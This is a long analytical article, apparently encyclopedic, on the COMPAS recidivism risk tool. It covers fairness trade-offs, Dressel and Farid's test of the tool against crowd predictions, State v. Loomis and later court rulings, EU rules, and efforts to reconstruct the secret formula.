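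Whether either change is worthwhile depends on c, the harm of detaining one person as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one person from reoffending. If a high-risk label meant detention, the first constrained model would detain 277 fewer people and miss 190 more reoffenders, which is a gain only if c is above 0.69. Equalized odds would mean 212 fewer detainees and 110 more missed reoffenders, a gain only if c is above 0.52. These thresholds are high for violent crime. But the counts include every recorded offence that ProPublica treated as reoffending, some as minor as driving with an expired licence, and many people would refuse to jail someone to prevent that.

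### The same method on mortgages

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai draw on an earlier study of American mortgage applications to show that the problem extends beyond criminal justice. *AI and Housing Discrimination* (Zou and Khern-am-nuai, 2022) used about 2.9 million applications from 2019. In the recorded decisions, Black applicants' approval rate was 0.46 times that of other applicants. In the predictions of a model trained on those decisions, it was 0.33 times. The claim that the model amplified bias fits the evidence here, because the model learned from the same decisions whose bias the researchers were measuring.

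A fairness constraint then reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. In the test data, approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. Overall accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, but accuracy for Black applicants fell from 93% to 78%. The model approved 21,039 applicants whom lenders had rejected, up from 4,551.

The 2022 study treated those 16,488 additional approvals as a cost to lenders. It also found that the average approved loan for Black applicants fell from $258,250 to $163,820, and concluded that fairness made Black applicants, white applicants and lenders all worse off. The later article uses the same results to argue that lenders should not worry about the loss of accuracy.

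The later article interprets the lenders' side better. The study measures accuracy by agreement with lenders' past decisions, not by whether borrowers repaid. If lenders had wrongly rejected creditworthy Black applicants, a model that approved them would count as less accurate. But the data do not show how many of the new borrowers would have defaulted, so they cannot establish whether approving them would have cost lenders money.

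### Accuracy against a flawed record

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument in the reply, which does not depend on the amplification finding, is that courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but COMPAS predicts who will have a new recorded offence of any kind. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model can become less accurate at predicting arrests without becoming less accurate at predicting crime. A fairness constraint might even make it better at predicting crime.

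They also cite work by Emily Black and others on *model multiplicity*, the finding that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well. A developer may therefore be able to choose one with a smaller racial gap without losing accuracy. That could be possible in Broward, but in their own search with the equal-labels constraint, accuracy fell as the gap narrowed.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues had acknowledged the problem with arrests, and they counted only violent reoffending partly because they thought police records of serious crime were less prone to racial bias than records of minor offences. The reply's tests cover all reoffending, so they do not measure the cost of fairness that the 2017 study estimated. The objection still applies to that estimate if records of violence are biased too.

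Suppose police record 60% of violent reoffending by Black defendants and 50% of violent reoffending by white defendants. A recorded risk of 30% then means a true risk of 50% for a Black defendant and 60% for a white one. A single cutoff on recorded risk would therefore detain Black defendants at a lower true risk than white defendants. To detain everyone with a true risk of at least 50%, a court would need a recorded-risk cutoff of 30% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants.

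In this example, biased records justify two cutoffs, but how far apart they should be depends on how much the recording differs. A rule that equalises detention rates sets the cutoffs far enough apart to close the whole gap in those rates, even if biased records explain only part of it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but they say it does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in arrests.

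To judge the size of that bias, they note that their estimate of 12 to 19% is similar to an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention that another study found. But their figure measures a difference in COMPAS scores between people whose criminal histories they did not compare. It does not measure how often police record violence by Black and white defendants, which a county would need to know to set the two cutoffs.

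Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that when a tool has a proven discriminatory effect, the company that sells it should have to show that the outcome the tool predicts and the data behind it are adequate. They also want these companies to make reasonable efforts to apply fairness constraints, and they say their findings could support ending automated risk assessment in criminal justice altogether.

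## Dressel and Farid's test of COMPAS against untrained people

Much of the argument over cutoffs and error rates assumed that a risk score predicts better than a person. Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, said she could find no research proving this, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). She and the computer scientist Hany Farid therefore made the comparison themselves. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), they reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending in Broward about as well as COMPAS, and that a formula with two inputs did too. They concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction".

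### Twenty strangers per defendant

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's error tables and wrote a short description of each, giving the person's age and sex, the current charge and whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether it was right and what their accuracy was so far. Each earned $1, plus $5 if their accuracy was above 65%.

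Individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, with a mean of 62% and a median of 64%, according to Bansak's reanalysis of their answers in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (2018). COMPAS was right for 65% of the defendants when a score of 5 or more was counted as a prediction of recidivism. Its lead over individuals was small but statistically significant, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018).

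Twenty participants judged each defendant, so Dressel and Farid could also take the majority answer. This pooled prediction was right for 67.0% of defendants, against 65.2% for COMPAS, and Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) adds that the two agreed on 69.2% of them. Together, the three figures imply this split of the 1,000 defendants:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
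| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd right | 507 | 163 |
| Crowd wrong | 145 | 185 |

The crowd predicted correctly for 18 more defendants than COMPAS did, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.3). Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* when they cite the experiment as showing that non-experts predicted "more accurately and fairly than AI".

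The descriptions left out race, but the crowd's errors still differed by race in the same way as those of COMPAS. The false positive rate for Black defendants was close to 40% for both, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* The crowd's false positive rate for all defendants was 32%. Bansak found that false positives were more common among Black defendants and false negatives among white ones, both for the crowd and for his own statistical models. In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel attributed the disparity to Black people being more likely to have prior crimes on their records, so that more of them are classed as higher risk. The 2016 proofs also cover human predictions, so one would expect such a disparity.

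Dressel and Farid then repeated the experiment with new participants and added race to the descriptions. Pooled accuracy hardly changed, at 66.5%, and the overall false positive rate stayed at 32%. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) reports that the participants still overpredicted reoffending by Black defendants and underpredicted it by white defendants.

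### Age and prior convictions

Dressel and Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. The formula was a linear classifier, which predicts reoffending if a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. Being younger or having more convictions moved a defendant closer to that threshold. The formula was right for 67% of defendants. Dressel and Farid also built more complicated models, but none improved on it.

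*Dressel and Farid (2018): Predicting recidivism*, a set of course notes, mentions that the two researchers assessed the algorithms on all 7,214 defendants but the participants on only 1,000 of them. The difference in sample matters little, since COMPAS was right for about 65% of both sets of defendants.

In its reply, equivant correctly said that the risk scale has six inputs, not 137, so the article was wrong to contrast 137 inputs with a formula that needs two. But the correction does not change any of the accuracies. A county that pays for the software still has reason to ask what the other inputs add if age and convictions alone predict recidivism as accurately.

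The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their formula on the same people they used to develop it. A model can fit chance patterns in its own sample, which makes it look more accurate than it would be for new people. A formula with two weights and one threshold can fit few such patterns in a sample of thousands of defendants. Bansak also trained a logistic regression with seven inputs on other defendants and tested it on the 1,000 from the experiment. Its predictions were correct for 67 to 69% of them.

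equivant had a stronger point about the lack of an outside sample. A formula fitted to some Broward defendants and tested on others has the benefit of local patterns of offending and policing, whereas Northpointe had not fitted COMPAS to the county. The formula might do worse in another state. On the other hand, a county with good records could fit its own at little cost.

The company also welcomed the result as confirmation that COMPAS met an "increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70". The crowd's AUC was 0.71, so meeting that standard is a weak reason to buy the software. equivant had a stronger argument when it noted that pooled predictions have well-known advantages. Courts do not poll twenty people about each defendant, so the individual accuracy of 62% is the more relevant figure.

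A yes-or-no prediction also shows only which side of 50% a defendant's risk falls on, and a court choosing between jail, supervision and release needs to know more than that. Bansak treated the share of the twenty participants who answered yes as the crowd's estimate of risk and compared it with how many defendants reoffended. The crowd was overconfident, with too many nearly unanimous answers. Its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.240, where lower is better. Giving every defendant the sample's base rate of 48% would have produced 0.249, only slightly worse, while Bansak's regression achieved about 0.21. He grants that Dressel and Farid never presented the votes as probabilities, and he did not run the same test on COMPAS.

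### Feedback, base rates and information

Holsinger and colleagues, half of whom worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, argued that the experiment gave its participants an "edge" because the descriptions contained almost only facts that predict reoffending and the feedback trained participants. They speculated that some participants may have already known about criminal justice or searched the internet for the best predictors to earn the $5. The possibility of a search is a weak defense of COMPAS, since software that a stranger can match after a quick search is not very useful. Their point about feedback was more serious, and they expected participants to be much less accurate without it.

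Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested this with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. Participants chose a probability from a 30-point scale, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a yes. A random draw decided who got feedback. The study used the same 1,000 Broward defendants twice, asking some participants about any new arrest and others only about arrests for violence. These are the shares of correct predictions, counting only the last ten answers of participants who got feedback:

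| | Any offence (48% reoffended) | Violent offence (11% reoffended) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression by Lin and colleagues | 68% | 89% |
| Answering no every time | 52% | 89% |

In the original setting, participants did only two points worse without feedback, so the collapse that Holsinger and colleagues expected did not happen there. For violent offences, people were 29 points behind COMPAS without feedback and 6 points behind with it. Participants predicted far too much violence even though the instructions repeatedly gave the low base rate.

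The 29-point gap shows that people overestimate how common violent reoffending is, since someone who answered no every time would have matched COMPAS. It does not measure how well people can tell more dangerous defendants from less dangerous ones.

To study that, Lin and colleagues looked at how people ranked defendants. They also added two groups scored with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), the tool used in the study from which ProPublica took its method. One group was 1,954 probationers in a southwestern state, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail. The other was 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state, 29% of whom were rearrested. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw a fuller description with ten risk factors from the LSI-R, such as education, work and drinking.

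With the short descriptions, people without feedback ranked defendants about as well as the algorithms did. With the fuller ones, they fell behind. If a probation office could supervise only the half of each group that looked riskiest, it would reach these shares of the eventual reoffenders:

| Ranking by | Southwestern group | Midwestern group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without feedback | 58% | 57% |
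| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Logistic regression by Lin and colleagues | 80% | 66% |

Choosing half at random would reach 50%. The gap between people and the LSI-R is only four or five reoffenders in the midwestern group, but it is large in the southwestern one. Participants did about as well with the extra facts as before. The regression did better because it used facts that people did not.

### From online participants to judges

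No judges took part in either study. A judge hears lawyers and witnesses, reads victims' statements and sees the defendant in person, and much of this has no bearing on risk. Lin and colleagues gave participants only facts that help predict reoffending, so their results do not show how well anyone predicts from a full case file. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, told Route Fifty that excess information in court can introduce biases, and that non-experts can compete with algorithms when someone tells them "to focus on the right things".

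In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Dressel and Farid defended giving online participants feedback, arguing that it made up for their lack of the experience that judges and probation officers gain over the years. But Lin and colleagues note that even experienced judges may never learn what became of the people they sentenced or released. The people judges do see again are mostly those who got into trouble, which probably teaches judges to overestimate reoffending.

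Older research comparing algorithms with professionals favours the algorithms. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies in which statistical methods reliably beat human judgement, including for violence and other crime. According to Holsinger and colleagues, predictions tend to get worse when probation officers override a tool's classification, usually to supervise someone more closely. Holsinger and colleagues were surprised that Dressel and Farid had left out this literature, which goes back to the 1920s. This research gives some reason to doubt that Broward's judges would have beaten COMPAS, but these experiments did not test the judges.

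### Language models on the same defendants

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo the same descriptions and question that Dressel and Farid had used. None was more accurate than the crowd, and the best model came close to COMPAS only when the prompt included the defendant's race. The models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, most of all for Hispanic defendants, whereas the crowd and COMPAS came close to the true overall rate. The models' answers agreed with people's more often than with COMPAS's.

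When Mallari and colleagues added the COMPAS score or the human predictions to the prompt, accuracy rose, in some cases above that of people. Adding a photograph also changed the answers, apparently regardless of what it showed, and an instruction to ignore race and other protected characteristics could almost eliminate predictions of reoffending.

The best models are now much better than those three, and two studies from 2026 address the question only indirectly. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used charges, ages and criminal records from the Broward file to write 300 cases for GPT-5.2. In 200 of them, the researchers swapped the defendant's name or race to see whether the model's answer flipped. The answer flipped more often than in a set of invented cases given to eleven models. Such flips are a defect in a tool for judging people, but the test did not measure accuracy.

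*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) examined prediction for a different set of defendants. A language model's forecasts added nothing to what the recorded facts explained about who reoffended. Those facts predicted reoffending poorly, and the model's general knowledge of crime did not make up for this.

### A ceiling at about two in three

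Very different methods reach nearly the same accuracy on the Broward file. COMPAS was right for 65% of defendants, the crowd and the two-input formula for 67%, and the most complex of Bansak's models for 67 to 70%. The methods also tend to be wrong about the same people. COMPAS and the crowd were both wrong about 185 of the 1,000 defendants. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 115. More data of the same sort may not help. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, found that adding data about defendants' neighbourhoods in Broward barely improved predictions but substantially widened the racial gap in false positive rates.

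Farid's interpretation that "there's no signal" is too strong, because an accuracy of 67% can reflect a real but modest signal. Suppose that half of all defendants have a two-in-three chance of reoffending, the other half have a one-in-three chance, and a model estimates each person's chance exactly. Its predictions would still be right only 67% of the time, because a third of the people in each half would do the less likely thing. But it would identify a group that reoffends at twice the rate of the other.

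The ceiling on accuracy may also be particular to the Broward data. The descriptions lacked facts about work and drug use, and the outcome was only a recorded charge. In the LSI-R groups, ten more facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly changed its accuracy, so extra information can be useful even when accuracy stays flat. COMPAS collects some of the facts missing from the descriptions and did no better in Broward, though it might have if Northpointe had fitted it to the county.

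Dressel told Scientific American that 65 to 70% accuracy is too low for a tool that can keep someone in jail for weeks before trial. If she is right, the same objection applies to a judge who detains people based on a prediction from the same few facts, even without software.

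## State v. Loomis: a secret score at sentencing

A defendant can ask a judge which facts led to a prediction that he will reoffend, and argue about how much they matter. A COMPAS score gives him less to dispute because Northpointe does not disclose how it weights the facts. Eric Loomis claimed that this secrecy violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, after a Wisconsin judge saw his scores and sent him to prison for six years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its article. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) allows judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but it limits what they may use the scores for and requires a written warning with each one.

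### The sentence

Prosecutors charged Loomis in early 2013 with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. In a plea deal, he admitted trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", a Wisconsin procedure that lets the judge take them into account.

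The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high on all three risk scales (pretrial, general and violent). The report also included a warning from the corrections department that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as sentencing factors. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis he was ruling out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. Horne sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision, from a possible maximum of seventeen and a half years in total.

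Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison and that Judge Horne did not know which state's population the software had compared Loomis with. Horne answered that the score had only corroborated his own conclusions and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded on appeal that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS, so the dispute was about whether a judge may consider such a score at all.

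### Accuracy, individual justice and gender

Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including twelve previous arrests and four new arrests or charges while on probation. He could correct mistakes in those answers and argue that other facts made the score wrong.

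This opportunity has some value, because if three of the twelve arrests had belonged to another man, the corrections department could have rerun the software with the right number. Secrecy does more harm when the answers are right but the formula is questionable. More than one COMPAS input depends on past arrests, so the same arrests may count twice. Without the weights, a defendant cannot show how much this raises his score or check that the software calculated the score correctly. The software probably also used inputs other than the 21 answers, which were all about criminal history.

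Researchers can test a secret formula without seeing it, and the justices reviewed several validation studies. New York had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study. Even a good result would show only that the scores are accurate on average, which does not help a defendant who thinks the formula misjudges people like him.

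Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The justices agreed that letting the score decide the sentence would raise due process problems. They thought, however, that a judge who weighs the score with other evidence knows more about the defendant, and that the alternative is often intuition. Their point about intuition is a good one, because a judge who treats twelve arrests as a bad sign is also generalising from other people. But a defence lawyer can explain to the judge why those arrests are misleading, and the judge can change his mind.

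The formula's secrecy hampered the court when it considered the argument about gender. Loomis believed that the formula counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that the corrections department used the same assessment for everyone and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. The justices did not settle which side was right, but they held that the use of gender "promotes accuracy", because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both.

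That reasoning fits Loomis's account of the formula better than the state's. If being male adds points, the score can reflect men's higher rate of reoffending. Ranking men only against men removes that difference from the decile, so a man and a woman could both be in decile 8 even if he was much more likely to reoffend. The court therefore approved the use of gender because of a benefit that using it may not have provided.

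The justices also found no proof that Horne had relied on gender. They noted that Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, which might have been stronger. In 1976 the US Supreme Court used the Equal Protection Clause to strike down an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer, even though the state had statistics to support the distinction.

### What a judge may do with the score

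Under the ruling, judges may not use risk scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and to set conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring. The score must not be the deciding factor, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

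These rules are hard to apply together. For someone in Loomis's position, the alternative to supervision in the community is prison, so a judge who uses a score to help decide that supervision would be unsafe is also using it to help decide on prison. Horne had openly done this when he ruled out probation, and the justices upheld the sentence largely because he later said that the score had made no difference. A more consistent rule, which the court did not adopt, would let judges use a low score to keep someone out of prison but never use a high score to send someone there.

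Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to maintain, since any factor a judge weighs can change a close decision.

The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use and to give these warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weights factors and calculates scores.
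- The scores are based on group data and identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and no study has validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
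- The tool was meant for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices expected the state to revise the list as new evidence appeared, for example after a Wisconsin validation study.

### A warning in place of an explanation

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that these warnings are unlikely to change how judges use the scores. The warnings do not indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score, and most judges lack the knowledge to work this out themselves. A number can also act as an "anchor", pulling a judge's own estimate towards it without the judge noticing. The comment recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose methods are secret.

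The facts of the case support this criticism. Horne had a written warning against using the scores to decide on prison, but he still cited them as a reason for ruling out probation. The justices treated the warning as evidence that he knew the scores' limits. Horne later said the scores had not affected the sentence. He may well have been sincere, but a judge who had anchored on a score would not be aware of it.

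The warning about minority offenders is especially hard to use. In Broward, Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar recorded rates, so a judge who discounted a Black defendant's decile score of 8 as too high would make the prediction less accurate by that measure. A judge who worried instead about biased arrest records could not tell from the warning how large the bias is.

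Some evidence suggests that judges give risk tools a good deal of weight. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) cites a survey in which half of Virginia's judges said they relied equally on the state's risk tool and their own experience. That tool was not COMPAS, however, and the survey did not test whether warnings change its influence.

In her concurrence, Justice Shirley Abrahamson went beyond the warning, saying that judges should also explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. It is unclear how a trial judge could do this when the state's highest court could not. Abrahamson reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" and had dissented when it refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

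She also cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and others, in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. That study and Dressel and Farid's two-input formula weaken the case for tolerating secrecy, because a court that can get the same accuracy from a short formula gives up little by requiring one the defendant can read.

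Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the justices had failed to protect due process. Northpointe's successor, equivant, took the ruling as an endorsement and tells customers in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state can continue to use COMPAS to aid judges.

### The Supreme Court declines the case

Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court in October 2016 to hear his case. The following March, the justices invited the federal government to give its view. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in May 2017, advised them to refuse, and they did so on 26 June without giving reasons. The refusal left the state ruling in place but did not endorse it.

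The government thought that secret scores raised serious questions but that Loomis's case was a poor one for answering them. Horne had said the sentence would have been the same without the score, the Wisconsin court had not established how COMPAS used gender, and Loomis had conceded that racial bias was not at issue. Few other courts had considered such tools at sentencing.

The government's lawyers compared the secret score to the confidential recommendations that federal probation officers may give judges. Appeals courts allow these as long as the defendant can see the underlying facts. But a recommendation is an opinion about what the judge should do, whereas a risk score is a factual claim about how often similar people reoffend, and it can be false even when every answer on the questionnaire is true. The government conceded that a secret method could hide "a flawed actuarial approach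 that a defendant cannot effectively counter". It added that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided this problem by developing public tools, which let defendants see how each factor counts.

The U.S. Department of Justice also said that, in other cases, due process might be at risk if a defendant could not see the answers used to score him, or if the score fed into a formula that set a presumptive prison term.

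### Later rulings

In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals decided a case much like the first of these, three days before the Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. A man on probation had received only the cover page of his Level of Service Inventory-Revised assessment. State law allowed the judge to assign him to stricter supervision only if that tool rated him at least a moderate risk. The court held that withholding the rest of the assessment violated due process, and it ordered the trial court to show him every question, answer and numeric score.

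The judges did not mention *Loomis*, and the two rulings are compatible, because Walls's score had a legal effect that Loomis's supposedly did not. But Walls was also entitled to more information than Loomis, including the number of points for each answer. Those points show how much each answer matters, which is close to what Northpointe withheld. The order excluded proprietary material, though only because Walls had not asked for any.

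Iowa's courts have mostly avoided the constitutional question. According to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018), the state's highest court declined in December 2018 to rule on another tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, in three cases because the defendants had not objected at sentencing. The Iowa Court of Appeals did the same in 2021, but held that state law lets judges consider risk tools as "pertinent information". To raise the issue on appeal, defence lawyers have to object at the sentencing hearing, when they may know almost nothing about the tool.

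A civil suit over parole is the closest that defendants have come to seeing the COMPAS formula. People serving life sentences in New York for crimes they committed as juveniles sued the state's parole board, arguing among other things that it relied on COMPAS without knowing how the tool treated youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was 13 when a court convicted him. At 26 he had a high score for violence, and the board had denied him parole three times. The formula's weights matter a great deal in a case like his because Northpointe's violence formula gives a higher score to people who were first arrested young, while the plaintiffs argued that the Constitution requires the board to consider children's lesser culpability.

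In February 2021, the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models for its general and violent scales, along with the data on its norm group. Northpointe then tried to keep them from the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who had criticised COMPAS and tried to reconstruct its formula. The company said giving her access would threaten its "very existence". In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this argument, finding that the plaintiffs needed her analysis and that a confidentiality order left little risk of competitive harm.

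The order shows that a court can have a secret formula tested without making it public, as courts often do with source code in patent disputes. It is less helpful to an ordinary defendant, who rarely has an expert or years to litigate. Even in this case, the lawyers could not show the models to the prisoners who had been scored, or discuss the models with them. By February 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the court had told both sides to discuss a settlement.

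Little precedent exists on the constitutional limits of such tools, and Lu (2025) still treats *Loomis* as the basic framework, though the decision binds only Wisconsin courts.

### Duties to disclose and explain

American legislatures have more often required judges to consider risk scores than required developers to explain them. Kentucky, for instance, already required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment when the Wisconsin court ruled. An exception is Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial tools, which lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate them, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy to block discovery. A similar law for sentencing would have given Loomis the access he asked for.

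The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The Act classes tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk if they use more than profiling or personality traits, and sets requirements for their data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these tools until December 2027 at the latest.

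The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal effects for them. The authority that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to disclose the system's weights. Horne told Loomis that the score had corroborated his own view of the crime and the criminal record. That explanation might satisfy much of such a duty, but it would still leave Loomis unable to test the score.

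### COMPAS and its successors in prisons

New York's prisons have also used COMPAS. In *Mrani v. New York State Department of Corrections and Community Supervision*, a lawsuit in progress in 2022, the plaintiff sought COMPAS risk and needs documents of the kind described in the prison system's Directive 8500.

Michigan's 2017 manual covers COMPAS in presentence reports. The state planned to start testing a separate tool in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The non-profit Recidiviz helped develop this tool to assign prisoners to security levels, which affect how freely they can move and which programmes they can join. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the state expects it to predict violence about 30% more accurately. In its announcement, the state did not explain how officials had calculated that figure, what information the tool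 uses or whether staff can override it.

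## Rebuilding the score: interpretable models in place of COMPAS

Northpointe kept the weights in its COMPAS formula secret, but the data that ProPublica released include the raw scores, along with the ages and criminal records of the people scored. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used these data in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* to reconstruct part of the formula. They concluded that Northpointe had misdescribed the effect of age, that ProPublica had misjudged the role of race because it guessed wrong about that effect, and that courts do not need secret models. Rudin had already helped to develop an alternative program that searches for very short lists of prediction rules. The list it found for Broward has three rules and is about as accurate as COMPAS.

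### Reading age off the lowest scores

In Northpointe's published formula, only age and age at first arrest lower a raw score. Among 40-year-olds, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone who was first arrested at 40 and has no other risk factors. If the data contain such a person at nearly every age, the bottom edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues confirmed that their data included people of most ages with no criminal record and a recent first arrest. The data lacked answers to the questions on work, education and drugs, so they had to assume that some of these people also had the lowest possible scores on those questions.

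If the formula in the guide were right, the bottom edge would be a straight line. It is a curve, which they approximated with straight segments. For the violence score, the slopes are:

| Age | Change in raw score per year |
| --- | --- |
| Under 22 | −0.205 |
| 22 to 34 | −0.070 |
| 35 to 47 | −0.040 |
| 48 and over | −0.026 |

Ageing from 18 to 21 therefore lowers the violence score by about 0.6 points, as much as 24 years of ageing after 48. The general score falls more gently with age, with slopes from −0.056 for people under 33 to −0.021 for people over 50. The curves cannot separate the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because the two are equal for the people along the edge. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the article, Chouldechova calls the reconstruction "methodical statistical detective work".

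The reconstruction worked less well for criminal history. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each general score and trained several models to predict the remainder from people's records. The typical error was about 0.5 points, more than twice the width of decile 5. They took this to mean that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history, which would be strange for a tool whose maker lists criminal involvement among its main inputs.

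### Race and the age brackets

ProPublica grouped everyone aged 25 to 45 together in the regression that produced its "45 percent more likely" figure. But the general score falls by almost 0.9 points between those ages on the reconstructed curve, which is more than four times the width of decile 5.

The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants are also younger within the middle age bracket, their scores will be higher for that reason, and a regression that includes age only as a bracket will attribute the difference to race.

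Rudin and colleagues thought that using a better age term in the same regression would miss the larger point about secrecy. They instead tested whether knowing a person's race helped to predict the part of the score that the age curve left unexplained. Adding race lowered the error of their best model only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.506, and they concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are known.

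Their results allow a larger role for race than that. Adding race to their linear model reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.562, so the mean squared error fell by about 0.0125. Splitting people into two equal groups reduces the squared error by a quarter of the squared gap between the groups, so this fall corresponds to an average gap of roughly 0.22 points. That is about one decile in the middle of the scale, which a defendant would notice. The gap does not show that COMPAS uses race, because it could come from the missing answers about work and drugs. The age curve is a good reason to distrust the 45% figure, but it is only weak evidence that the true figure is close to zero.

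Rudin and colleagues also used ProPublica's regression to criticize its comparison of error rates. By adjusting for age and criminal record in the regression, they argued, the reporters had implied that a score using only those facts would be acceptable, yet the comparison of error rates adjusts for neither. To illustrate the problem, they tested a rule that uses only age and predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gap in false positive rates for COMPAS is about 21 points, so age alone can produce a gap about half as large.

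The age rule is more useful for showing that a gap in error rates can arise without anything hidden in the formula than for showing that the gap is fair. A reader who considers unequal error rates unfair can reply that the age rule is unfair too.

### Long records, low scores

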